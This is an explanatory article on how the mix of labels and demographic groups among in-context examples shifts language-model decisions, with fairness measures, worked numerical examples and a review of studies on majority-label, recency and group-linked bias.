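# How the mix of in-context examples biases the decisions of language models

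## What does it mean for examples in a prompt to bias a decision?

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Companies and researchers increasingly use these models for decisions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a message is phishing, whether a complaint should go to a human, or whether to grant a loan. They often write a few solved cases into the prompt (the text the model receives), followed by the new case, so that the model continues the pattern. This is called in-context learning. Each solved case, an input with its answer, is an in-context example, which papers also call a "demonstration" or "shot".

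The solved cases in a prompt show the model what the task is and what an answer should look like. They also carry possibly unintended statistics, such as how often the answer was "deny" and which people were denied. When most of the examples are denials, or most of the approvals go to men, the model's decisions on new cases may shift in the same direction.

The vocabulary comes largely from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. Zero-shot prompting gives the model an instruction and no examples. Few-shot prompting adds some examples, typically 10 to 100 in the paper's experiments, because that was how many fitted into GPT-3's input. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, adding many examples raised accuracy from 64.3% to 71.2%. Examples in a prompt don't change the model's weights, the numbers that store what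 it learned in training. Fine-tuning does change them, through further training, usually on thousands of labelled cases. Any influence the prompt's examples have therefore lasts only while they stay in the prompt.

### From a prompt to a decision

The small invented prompt below, for screening loans, describes each applicant as a string of features and values. *Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) compared this format with others on loan data from Ghana, Germany and the United States.

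```
Decide whether to approve each loan application.

age is 45, sex is male, term is 24 months, purpose is car        -> approve
age is 29, sex is female, term is 48 months, purpose is studies  -> deny
age is 51, sex is male, term is 12 months, purpose is furniture  -> approve
age is 34, sex is female, term is 36 months, purpose is car      ->
```

The last line is the case to decide. Call it *x*, call the examples above it *C* (along with any instructions), and call the set of permitted labels *Y*, here "approve" and "deny". The model scores each label as a continuation of the prompt, and the label with the highest score wins:

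$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in Y} \; p(y \mid x, C)$$

Suppose the model gives "approve" a probability of 0.55 and "deny" 0.45, so the applicant gets the loan. With a different set of examples, most of them denials, the probabilities for the same applicant might become 0.48 and 0.52, and the model would refuse her even though her application hasn't changed. In the most basic sense, examples bias a decision when the application *x* stays fixed but changing the mix of examples in *C* changes p(y | x, C). This shift isn't necessarily a mistake, because examples can also hold accurate information about how common an outcome is.

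Under the highest-score rule, a study that counts decisions and a study that averages probabilities can report quite different sizes for the same effect. An applicant who starts at 0.95 will stay approved after losing a few points, so only borderline decisions flip. But Reif and Schwartz (2024) point out in *Beyond Performance* that even a slight tilt, with average probabilities of 55% and 45%, is compatible with a model that outputs the same label every time.

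The formula also fits some current systems better than others. In *System1-Arena*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 30 models on the same decision tasks and needed more than one way to obtain the scores. For open models, they read the probability of each label at the point where the answer begins, which matches the formula almost exactly. Closed models such as GPT-6 Luna had to write a number for each option as text. A few, including Claude Opus 5.5, cannot answer without reasoning first, so the final label depends on that reasoning as well as on *x* and *C*. A newer kind of model returns a probability for every option directly and writes no text. OpenAI announced the general release of one such service in October 2026 (*Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API*). Where a provider exposes no probabilities, researchers count how often the model writes each label over many cases.

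### Label mix, group mix, and the base rate within each group

People often describe a set of examples as "balanced" without saying what is balanced. At least three properties matter:

- The label mix is the share of examples that carry each label.
- The group mix is the share that comes from each group of people.
- The base rate within a group is the share of that group's examples with the positive label, here "approve". One group's base rate minus the other's is the base-rate gap, and zero means no gap.

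A set of examples can look even on the first two counts and be badly lopsided on the last. For instance, a set of 16 might contain 8 men and 8 women, with 8 approvals and 8 denials.

| | Approve | Deny | Total | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 7 | 1 | 8 | 0.875 |
| Women | 1 | 7 | 8 | 0.125 |
| Total | 8 | 8 | 16 | 0.5 |

The approval rate in this set is 0.875 for men and 0.125 for women, a base-rate gap of 0.75 that someone who checked only the totals would miss. Someone looking for a pattern in the examples would find that the rule "approve the men, deny the women" is right in 14 cases out of 16.

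With eight men, eight women and eight approvals, the number of approvals that go to men determines the rest of the table. If *k* approvals go to men, then 8 − *k* go to women, and the gap is (2*k* − 8)/8. The gap can range from −1 to 1 with the same totals, and it is zero only when *k* = 4. Chance would seldom produce the table above. If the eight approvals fell at random among the 16 people, the gap would be zero about 38% of the time, 0.25 in either direction about 49% of the time, and 0.75 or more in either direction about 1% of the time. So a gap of 0.75 usually has a cause, but a small gap is the normal result of balancing only the totals.

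The labels can also be unbalanced when the two groups have equal base rates. If 6 of the 8 men and 6 of the 8 women get approvals, the base-rate gap is zero, but three-quarters of the labels are "approve". The overall share of approvals is the average of the two groups' base rates, weighted by group size, so equal base rates give equal numbers of each label only if both rates are one half.

The word "balanced" means different things in different papers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, also use 16 examples, and in their "balanced" condition half the examples come from the disadvantaged group and half carry the favourable label. The 7-and-1 table satisfies that definition. Azime and colleagues balance their examples by gender only. With two examples, they take one man and one woman, and if his label is "approve" and hers is "deny", the gap is 1. Xu, Janizek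 and colleagues (2025), working with medical images in *BiasICL*, separate the overall label mix from the rate within each group and advise people who build prompts to check both.

A set of examples can be uneven without anyone intending it. Labels taken from past decisions can reflect past discrimination, as Li and colleagues note of historical data generally. Convenience samples over-represent the groups that are most common in the available data, and men outnumber women in all three of Azime and colleagues' loan datasets. Automatic selection can add to the problem. In *A Large-Scale Dataset and Citation Intent Classification in Turkish with LLMs* (2025), the software picked too many examples of the most common class. Many systems now retrieve the cases most similar to the new one. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) found this more accurate than random choice in almost every setting, but the method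 puts no constraint on the mix of labels or groups.

### Measuring a gap in the decisions

The numbers so far describe only the examples. To find out whether the decisions are skewed, researchers need measures of the model's output on separate test cases. Suppose a model screens 20 men and 20 women, and we know who would repay. The figures are invented.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 15 | 10 |
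| Would repay, and the model approves | 12 | 6 |
| Would default | 5 | 10 |
| Would default, and the model approves | 1 | 1 |
| All approvals | 13 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that gets the positive decision from the model. Here it is 13/20 = 0.65 for men and 7/20 = 0.35 for women. The demographic parity difference is the absolute difference between the two rates, here 0.30, calculated without regard to who would repay.

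The equalized odds difference does not. It compares like with like, repayers with repayers and defaulters with defaulters. Among people who would repay, the model approves 12/15 = 0.80 of the men and 6/10 = 0.60 of the women, so the true positive rates differ by 0.20. Among people who would default, it approves 1/5 = 0.20 of the men and 1/10 = 0.10 of the women, so the false positive rates differ by 0.10. The equalized odds difference is the larger of these two gaps, 0.20. (Some papers use relatives of these measures. Li and colleagues average the two gaps, which would give 0.15 here, and they call the demographic parity difference "statistical parity difference".)

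A perfect model would approve everyone who would repay and nobody else, which means 15 of the 20 men and 10 of the 20 women. The selection rates would be 0.75 and 0.50, and the demographic parity difference would be 0.25. This equals the base-rate gap of the test set, because when every decision matches the true label, each group's selection rate is its base rate. The perfect model's demographic parity difference is only slightly lower than the flawed model's 0.30, although its equalized odds difference is zero.

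A model that makes no errors can therefore have a nonzero demographic parity difference, and must have one when base rates differ. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that if a model selects both groups at the same rate, the groups' error rates must add up to at least the gap between their base rates. Each wrong decision changes the number of approvals by at most one, so a group's selection rate can't differ from its base rate by more than its error rate. If the selection rates are equal and the base rates differ by 0.25, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.25. With 20 people in each group, that means at least five wrong decisions. For instance, the lender could approve 15 people from each group, and five of the women would default.

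Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds largely because it always permits the perfect predictor. They also objected that a model can satisfy demographic parity in an absurd way. For example, a model could approve ten men who would repay and ten women who would default. The selection rates would match exactly, but the equalized odds difference would be 1, the worst possible value.

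I wouldn't conclude that equalized odds is the better measure, though, because it treats the recorded labels as the truth. That may be reasonable when the label records whether the borrower repaid the loan. But if it records whether a loan officer approved the loan, a model that perfectly copies a prejudiced officer gets a score of zero, meaning no measured bias.

### Where a skewed decision can come from

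With the model's weights θ included, the scoring rule is p_θ(y | x, C). A skew can come from the examples *C*, from the earlier training that produced θ, or from real differences in the cases *x*. The measures above can't be used by themselves to distinguish these sources. In a general version of this problem, Hardt and colleagues proved that statistics of decisions, outcomes and group membership can be identical in situations that most people would judge very differently.

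Training can strongly bias a model's choice of label even when the input is meaningless. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, random English words and asked it to label them "hate" or "neutral". The model showed no preference. When the random words came from a collection of tweets used for hate-speech detection, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95. The words formed no sentences, but the association the model had learned in training between them and the label was enough to produce this result. Fei and colleagues distinguish this effect from a preference for certain label names, which also comes from training, and from the effect of the examples in the prompt.

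In one of their tests, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, predict which criminal defendants would not reoffend. With no examples in the prompt, the share it predicted would not reoffend differed by 0.61 between two racial groups, so examples can't have caused the gap. Real differences between the groups might explain part of it. But among defendants who did not reoffend, the shares still differed by 0.78. An accurate model would have no gap here, whatever the groups' base rates. Much of the skew must come from how the trained model handles these records.

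To isolate the effect of the examples, an experimenter has to keep the model and the test cases the same and change only *C*. It also helps if the groups in the test cases have equal base rates, because a perfect model would then show no gap between them. Xu and colleagues used a skin-lesion test in which about 25% of cases were malignant among both light-skinned and dark-skinned patients. They then varied the share of malignant examples in the prompt, first overall and then within each group.

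## Do models favour the label that appears most often in the examples?

Since GPT-3, researchers have run experiments that change only the examples and keep the model and test cases fixed. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four sentences from film reviews, each labelled "Positive" or "Negative", and had it label new sentences. Half of the test sentences were positive, so a model with no preference would use each label about half the time. When one label appeared more often in the four examples, GPT-3 usually favoured it heavily. Zhao and colleagues named this tendency majority label bias.

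The imbalance is most extreme with a single example, because only one label appears. On a task with 14 topics to choose from, adding one example lowered average accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%. Zhao and colleagues attribute such drops to GPT-3 repeating the example's label. The model also repeated answers from the prompt when there was no fixed list to choose from. After four completed factual statements, such as where a person was born, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the four in the prompt, although the correct answer was among those four in only 24.7% of cases.

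The order of the examples also affected GPT-3's predictions. When two positive examples were followed by two negative ones, it strongly preferred "Negative", even though the labels were balanced. This is recency bias, the tendency to predict the labels of the last examples in the prompt. It could outweigh the effect of the more frequent label. When three positive examples were followed by one negative, nearly 90% of the predictions were negative.

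Four examples can stand in 24 different orders, and Zhao and colleagues tried them all for ten sets of examples. Reordering alone could move accuracy from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 93.4%. A low score didn't always mean that the model couldn't tell good reviews from bad ones. For one prompt that produced far too many positive predictions, Zhao and colleagues found that requiring a probability of 0.68 for "Positive", instead of 0.5, would have given 94% accuracy. The prompt and the model's own leanings had mostly moved all the scores in one direction. (This observation is the basis of their calibration method.)

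### Sweeps over the whole range of mixes

With four examples, the only uneven mixes are three to one and four to none. Gupta, Roychowdhury and colleagues (2023) tested many more mixes in *How Robust are LLMs to In-Context Majority Label Bias?* and concluded that the earlier claim was only partly true. They used five open models trained to follow instructions, with 7 to 40 billion parameters, and raised the share of one label in the prompt from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, which gives 11 mixes. The tasks included BoolQ, which consists of yes/no questions about general knowledge, and RTE, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They also tested 15 selected mixes on a three-class task, sorting tweets about the conspiracy theory that 5G causes COVID-19.

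Gupta and colleagues scored the models with weighted F1. The F1 of a label combines precision (the share of cases given the label that deserve it) with recall (the share of deserving cases that get it), and the weighted version averages over the labels by how common they are in the test set. Their main measure, RobustnessBoundary@10 or RB@10, is the share of mixes at which a model stays close to its own best score:

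$$\text{RB@10} = \frac{\text{number of mixes with weighted F1 within 10\% of the best}}{\text{number of mixes tested}}$$

The largest model, Falcon-40B, scored as follows with and without a description of the task at the top of the prompt.

| Task | Labels | Examples in the prompt | RB@10 with instructions | RB@10 without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 2 | 50 | 90.9% | 54.6% |
| RTE | 2 | 10 | 100% | 72.7% |
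| COVID-5G tweets | 3 | 28 | 53.3% | 33.3% |

On BoolQ, Falcon-40B fell more than 10% below its best at one mix out of 11 with instructions, and at five without them. The instructions made a large difference at the extreme mixes but little at moderate ones. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a model given a description of the task relies less on the examples to identify the task. This would also explain why larger models were generally more robust with instructions, while without them Falcon-40B had the same RB@10 on BoolQ as two OpenLlama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

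A model with a high RB@10 performs steadily but can still be inaccurate or biased. A model that answered "yes" to every BoolQ question, whatever the prompt, would have an RB@10 of 100% and a weighted F1 of about 0.47, since 62% of the answers are "yes". The smaller OpenLlama model averaged an F1 of 0.44 with instructions, so its RB@10 of 63.6% on this task is weak evidence that it was using the questions at all.

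Reif and Schwartz covered many more tasks and measured bias directly. They tested Llama-2 7B and 13B and Mistral 7B on 197 two-label tasks, always with eight examples. For every task they built two sets of examples at each level of imbalance, from four of each label up to eight of one. When the labels were uneven, each label was the majority in one of the two sets.

One of their two measures, the relative standard deviation of class-wise accuracy (RSD), compares how well the model does on each label. If acc_y is the accuracy on cases whose true label is y, and acc is the accuracy overall, then

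$$\text{RSD} = \frac{1}{acc}\sqrt{\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y}(acc_y - acc)^2}$$

Suppose a test has equal numbers of "approve" and "deny" cases, and a model gets 90% of the "approve" cases and 50% of the "deny" cases right. Its overall accuracy is 0.70, the accuracy on each label differs from that by 0.20, and the RSD is 0.20/0.70, or about 0.29. A model that is equally accurate on both labels has an RSD of zero.

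Their other measure, BiasScore, uses probabilities. Reif and Schwartz average the probability that the model gives each label, first over the cases with the same true label and then across the labels, so that an uneven test set doesn't count as bias. They then compare the result p̄ with an even split:

$$\text{BiasScore} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y \in Y}\left|\bar{p}(y) - \frac{1}{|Y|}\right|$$

With two labels and average probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the score is 0.05.

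Neither measure rose notably until the rarer label had only one or none of the eight examples. Performance also changed little until that point. Instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow instructions, were less sensitive to the imbalance than base models, which have learned only to continue text. Reif and Schwartz concluded that for most tasks label imbalance matters little unless it is severe.

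That conclusion holds for the size of the bias, but it doesn't follow that moderate imbalance leaves the predictions where they were. BiasScore has no direction, and the averages combine sets that push towards one label with sets that push towards the other. Take a model that gives "yes" an average probability of 0.58 after balanced examples, for a score of 0.08. Suppose uneven examples move this by 0.05 towards the commoner label. With more "yes" examples the average becomes 0.63 and the score 0.13; with more "no" examples it becomes 0.53 and the score 0.03. The mean of the two scores is 0.08, exactly as before, even though the two prompts differ by ten points in how much probability they give to "yes". In general, for an existing lean *b* and a push *s*,

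$$\frac{|b+s| + |b-s|}{2} = \max(|b|, |s|)$$

so the average stays flat until the push is larger than the lean. The base version of Llama-2 7B had an average BiasScore of 0.077 across the full set of tasks, which leaves room for pushes of several points that the averages wouldn't register. RSD also ignores direction, and opposite shifts can cancel in it in much the same way.

### The same accuracy with different decisions

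Accuracy and F1 can also stay almost constant while the decisions change. For example, suppose one model assesses 100 loan applicants, 50 of whom would repay, using two different prompts.

| | Examples with equal labels | Examples with mostly approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, and the model approves | 40 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Would default, and the model approves | 10 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 80 |
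| Weighted F1 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.66 |

With the second prompt, eight more people who would repay get a loan, and so do eight more who would default. The gain and the loss cancel in the accuracy, but 16 more people have been approved. Writing π for the share who would repay, and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates,

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{FPR})$$

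$$\text{selection rate} = \pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}$$

When π is one half and both rates rise by the same amount, accuracy doesn't change and the selection rate rises by that amount, here 0.16.

*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, November 2026) studies a model that grades another model's output, a common way to score AI systems. The grader, Llama-3.1-8B, was given four examples of graded answers, then accepted or rejected each answer to a set of questions about videos. Ahmad and colleagues changed the examples but kept the same 200 answers, of which human graders accepted 56.5%.

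| Accepted : rejected among the examples | Answers the model accepted | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 3 | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 63 |
| 2 : 2 (one set) | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 82 |
| 2 : 2 (another set) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 69 |
| 3 : 1 | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 73 |

The 3:1 prompt raised the acceptance rate by about 30 points, although its number of errors fell between those of the two balanced prompts. On a second set of videos, the model accepted 83.0% of the answers after the 3:1 examples and 61.5% or 66.0% after balanced ones, again without an unusual number of errors.

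The opposite skew had almost no effect. Ahmad and colleagues think the grader already tends to accept answers, so that examples with more acceptances strengthen this tendency and examples with more rejections only cancel it. Their figures fit this explanation poorly, because in three of the four tests with balanced examples the grader accepted slightly fewer answers than the humans did. They didn't record the grader's underlying scores, which could have settled the question. They also tested each skew with only one set of examples, and the 3:1 set contained a different mix of question types from the others, so some of the 30 points may be due to which examples it contained or to their order.

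### Why the size of the effect varies

Zhao and colleagues disagree with Gupta and colleagues partly because the first group counted predictions and the second scored their quality. The rest of the disagreement probably comes from real differences between the experiments.

Task difficulty is one factor, because a shift in the scores flips only borderline decisions. Suppose the examples add 0.5 to the log-odds of "approve", which is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that label. An applicant at 0.45 rises to 0.57 and gets the loan, but one at 0.10 rises only to about 0.15. On an easy task, where the model is confident about nearly every case, the same shift flips very few decisions. Gupta and colleagues' results are consistent with this. All five of their models scored higher on RTE than on BoolQ, with and without instructions, and RB@10 was higher on RTE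 in nine of the ten comparisons. However, the BoolQ prompts contained 50 examples and the RTE prompts only ten, so difficulty may not be the only reason.

The number of classes may also matter. Falcon-40B's RB@10 was 100% on RTE, which has two classes, and 53.3% on the tweets, which have three. This is weaker evidence than the size of the gap suggests, because RB@10 depends on which mixes the researchers include. The binary tasks used evenly spaced mixes, whereas the tweets used a selection of 15 mixes, some of which left out one or two of the classes.

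The degree of skew matters most clearly when one label is missing from the examples. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, including two from the 2026 Qwen3.5 series. The tasks were deliberately simple, such as reading "barks, fetches sticks" and answering "dog" or "cat". When all eight examples had the label "cat", the models got between 0% and 12% of the dog descriptions right, compared with 51% to 86% after balanced examples. For Qwen3-8B, going from seven "cat" examples to eight lowered the figure from 42% to zero. These percentages cover only the class the examples left out, so they exaggerate the loss in overall accuracy.

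Eight identical labels may also affect a model differently from a seven-to-one majority, because they give no sign that another answer is allowed, and a base model without instructions has little else to infer the options from. Liu found the same collapse in instruction-tuned models when the prompt was plain text. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using the chat format from its training shrank the gap between one-sided and balanced examples to 18 points. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the chat format reversed the pattern, so it isn't a reliable fix.

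Smaller skews moved the probabilities too. In a version with four animals, Liu compared balanced examples with sets in which five of the eight examples were labelled "dog". The average probability of "dog" for dog descriptions rose from 0.33 to 0.52 in Pythia-1B, but only from 0.56 to 0.60 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.82 to 0.88 in Qwen3-8B. A shift of four or six points would change few decisions on a task this easy, so a model can look robust in a sweep that measures accuracy even though the mix shifts its probabilities.

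### Tests on newer and larger models

Most of the models discussed so far are small by current standards. Szczęsny, Markiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging positional bias of LLM in-context learning*, tested models as large as Llama-3.3-70B. In their most uneven dataset, tweets that each express one of four emotions, only 8.7% of the test tweets express optimism. They compared randomly sampled examples, with whatever mix of classes resulted, with sets that contained the same number from each class in random order.

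| Model | F1 on "optimism", random examples | F1 on "optimism", equal labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.568 | 0.618 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.439 | 0.497 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.619 | 0.628 |

The largest model gained least, which agrees with the earlier evidence on model size. But random sampling often leaves out a rare class. If 8.7% of the available examples express optimism, a random set of four has none about 69% of the time, and a random set of twelve has none about a third of the time. The gain could therefore come from having at least one example of optimism in the prompt, rather than from having equal numbers of each emotion.

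Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making*, report how well Qwen3.5-27B, a larger model from 2026, judged whether single steps in a chain of reasoning were correct. The model first saw 689 examples, of which 77% were correct steps. Its accuracy on new steps was 84.85%, but it rejected only 42 of the 104 wrong ones. It called about 89% of the test steps correct when the true share was 77%, so it used the common label more often than that label appeared in either the examples or the test steps.

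This looks like majority label bias, but Mo and colleagues didn't run the same test with balanced examples, so some of the leniency may come from the model itself or from the difficulty of spotting errors. They did show that the examples held enough information to do better. A separate statistical predictor, which received the same examples in a numerical form produced by Qwen, rejected 93 of the 104 wrong steps. (This is the method that Mo and colleagues propose, so they had an interest in the contrast.)

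The missing comparison matters because a model can strongly favour one label even when the examples are balanced. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) tested five models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5-9B. They gave each model eight examples, with equal numbers of each label, and changed only the words used as labels. With "circle" and "square", all five models answered "circle" every time. With "strong" and "weak", every model used the two labels about equally often. In most of the one-sided cases, the model already favoured the same label without any examples. Some of the results need caution because four of the models scored close to chance on film-review sentiment, a task on which a much older and smaller GPT-3 model had reached 93% with a good order of examples. Something about the set-up may have lowered their scores.

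### Does order still matter?

Liu's experiments show a recency effect as extreme as any in the GPT-3 results. One "dog" example raised accuracy on the dog descriptions from 0% to 100% when it came last, after seven "cat" examples, but had no effect when it came first. At least for a small base model on a toy task, a decision can therefore depend more on the position of the minority examples than on their number.

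In larger instruction-tuned models the effect is much smaller on average. Szczęsny and colleagues arranged the same balanced examples in five ways, and average F1 over four datasets varied by 0.027 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.010 for Llama-3.3-70B. A slight recency bias remained. In all three models, F1 on the optimism class was 0.01 to 0.04 higher when all the optimism examples came last than when they came first. Scores on individual tasks varied more than the averages. In sarcasm detection, F1 for Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0.706 to 0.778 depending on the order.

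Order effects tend to shrink as the number of examples grows. *Seeing the Unseen*, a paper on detecting illicit promotions online, found that order mattered most with two classes and few examples. In that setting, the false alarm rate changed noticeably depending on whether the last example was illicit or benign, a direct sign of recency bias. The order of the examples can therefore determine whether a filter blocks a harmless message. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) found an exception for tasks such as mathematics, where each example includes worked reasoning. Across five random orders of the same examples, the spread in accuracy grew as the prompt got longer.

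*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) offers a partial explanation of why the effect can vanish on average. In the models it examined, the parts that read the examples gave more weight to later ones, but other parts counteracted this. With twelve examples, the two tendencies cancelled out, and shuffling the examples didn't change the average margin between the answers. Individual decisions could still change with the order.

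The position of the whole block of examples also matters. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, kept five examples in the same order and moved them together to the start or end of either the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's message) or the user's message. They tested ten open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Moving the block changed up to 45.5% of the smallest model's answers on a news-sorting task. Larger models generally changed fewer answers. On a task similar to RTE, moving the block from the user's message to the start of the system prompt changed over 20% of the answers from a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters and under 10% of the answers from the 70-billion version. Putting the examples early usually worked best, but the best position varied by model and task.

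Cobbina and Zhou counted changed answers without checking which label gained, so their results show that answers are unstable, not that they favour a label. Averaging over several prompts will remove much of the problem if the changes go equally often in both directions, but if they all favour "deny", averaging over prompts with the same skew will preserve the bias.

I found no test that varies the label mix in the examples given to a closed model released in 2026. The nearest evidence concerns order in a different kind of task. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) gave models several cases to process in one input and varied the positions of cases with different labels. Accuracy differed between the best and worst arrangements by 40 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 70 for GPT-5.4 nano. The cases were not solved examples, so these results don't measure recency bias in few-shot prompts,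 but they make it unsafe to assume that newer commercial models are no longer sensitive to order.

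## Do models pick up a link between a group and an outcome from the examples?

An uneven label mix can push the model towards the same answer for every new case. But the model can reproduce a base-rate gap between groups only by linking each person's group to their label in the examples and then applying that link to new people. If it does, the same set of examples can raise the selection rate for men and lower it for women without changing the overall share of approvals.

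### Income predictions for men and women

DecodingTrust, a broad 2023 evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, tested this. The models read descriptions of people from Adult, a dataset of US census records, and predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each prompt contained 32 solved examples, the most that would fit. The researchers built three sets of examples, in which the share of high earners among men was 0, 50 or 100 percentage points higher than the share among women. The 200 test cases had no such gap, so a perfect model would have predicted high earnings for men and women at the same rate.

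| Base-rate gap in the examples | GPT-3.5, demographic parity difference | GPT-3.5, equalized odds difference | GPT-4, demographic parity difference | GPT-4, equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0.033 | 0.057 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.026 | 0.062 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 1.0 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.34 |

Raising the gap from 0 to 0.5 changed almost nothing. Nearly all of the increase came at 1.0, where every man in the examples is a high earner and no woman is, so sex alone predicts all 32 labels. At 0.5, some examples always break that pattern. If 75% of the men and 25% of the women are high earners, for instance, a quarter of each sex are exceptions. In the experiments on label mix, the effects were also largest when one label was nearly or completely absent.

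These differences are noisy, though. If the test set contains 100 men and 100 women, and the model selects them at rates *p_m* and *p_w*, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_m(1-p_m)}{100}+\frac{p_w(1-p_w)}{100}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{100}+\frac{0.25}{100}} \approx 0.07$$

The demographic parity difference is also an absolute value, so chance differences don't average out to zero. With a standard error of 0.07, a model that treats the sexes identically would still score about 0.056 on average. GPT-3.5's scores of 0.033 and 0.026 are both below that, so the difference between them isn't meaningful. GPT-4's rise from 0.10 to 0.28 is more convincing. It corresponds to a net change of about 18 decisions out of 200, and if the same people appear in every condition, much of the sampling error cancels. For GPT-3.5, the net change is only about nine decisions. Each level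 also had only one set of examples, so some of the change could come from the particular people in each set.

The bias did not show up as lower accuracy. GPT-4 was right in 72.0% of cases after examples with no gap, 78.5% at a gap of 0.5 and 79.0% at 1.0. GPT-3.5's accuracy also rose, from 61.5% to 70.5%. A developer who chose among the three prompts by accuracy would have picked the one whose examples show only men earning well.

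The first row of the table shows that both models already treated men and women differently without any examples. Examples with a gap of 0.5 roughly halved the difference for GPT-4, and even the most skewed set left GPT-3.5 with a smaller demographic parity difference than it had without examples. So whether skewed examples add bias depends on what they are compared with. At least the most skewed set adds bias relative to examples with equal base rates, but the moderately skewed set seems to reduce it relative to no examples.

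### Examples with equal base rates on an unequal test set

A companion experiment reversed the arrangement. The test set had a base-rate gap of 0.5 in favour of men, and the examples had equal base rates for men and women. The researchers varied only the number of examples in the prompt.

| Number of examples | GPT-3.5: accuracy | Demographic parity difference | Equalized odds difference | GPT-4: accuracy | Demographic parity difference | Equalized odds difference |
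|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.0% | 0.46 | 0.49 | 85.5% | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 16 | 67.5% | 0.25 | 0.084 | 78.0% | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 32 | 63.5% | 0.19 | 0.10 | 75.0% | 0.30 | 0.13 |

Without examples, GPT-4's equalized odds difference was 0.95, close to the worst possible score. Among people at one or both of the true income levels, the model gave nearly all the men one answer and nearly all the women the other. With 32 examples, the difference fell to 0.13. The groups compared can be small (if 25 of 100 women are high earners, the women's true positive rate is based on 25 people), but this fall is far too large to be sampling error.

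The demographic parity figures are much harder to read. A perfect model would score 0.5 here, because that is the gap in the test set. GPT-4 went from 0.71, which is 0.21 too high, to 0.30, which is 0.20 too low. A model can also lower this measure simply by getting worse. Suppose it has the same true and false positive rates for both sexes. A group with base rate π then has a selection rate of FPR + π(TPR − FPR), and the difference between the groups is

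$$(\pi_m-\pi_w)(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}) = 0.5\,(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})$$

A model that guesses at random has equal true and false positive rates, so its demographic parity difference is zero, which looks perfectly fair. If half of the test cases are high earners, a model with 75% accuracy has a true positive rate 0.5 higher than its false positive rate, and its demographic parity difference would be 0.25 even if it treated the groups the same. GPT-4's difference of 0.30 is close to that. Much of the apparent gain on this measure could therefore reflect lost accuracy.

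Relying less on sex probably caused some of the loss in accuracy, because sex helped predict income in this test set. If 75% of the men and 25% of the women were high earners, someone guessing from sex alone would be right 75% of the time.

The experiment also can't show that equal base rates caused the improvement, because it only compares prompts with and without examples. It never compares 32 examples with equal base rates to 32 ordinary ones on the same test set. The earlier table suggests that much of the improvement came from having any examples at all, since GPT-4's demographic parity difference was about the same with base-rate gaps of 0 and 0.5.

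### Skin lesions and chest X-rays

Xu and colleagues ran a finer-grained version of the test on three vision language models from 2024: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one task, the models judged whether photographed skin lesions were malignant. The test had 104 images of patients with light or dark skin, with about 13 malignant lesions in each group. In the other task, the models looked for a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. That test had 50 images of men and 50 of women, and half of each set showed a pneumothorax. The researchers repeated each experiment three times with different examples in different orders.

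Xu and colleagues first varied the overall share of positive examples. The models' share of positive answers rose with it, in most cases almost in a straight line. The exceptions were two X-ray results in which every example was positive. The researchers left Claude out of this part because it declined to answer too many of the X-ray questions. Reif and Schwartz saw no such smooth rise, but their scores, unlike those of Xu and colleagues, did not show which answer a model favored.

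They then kept the number of examples constant and widened the gap between the groups' base rates in those examples. In most combinations of model and task, the model's answers followed the gap. On skin lesions, the share of "malignant" answers differed by up to about 30 percentage points between light-skinned and dark-skinned patients, although both groups had the same true rate. On X-rays, the largest difference between the sexes was closer to 10 points. Xu and colleagues use the term "group majority label bias" for a model's tendency to favour whichever label was common among examples from the patient's own group.

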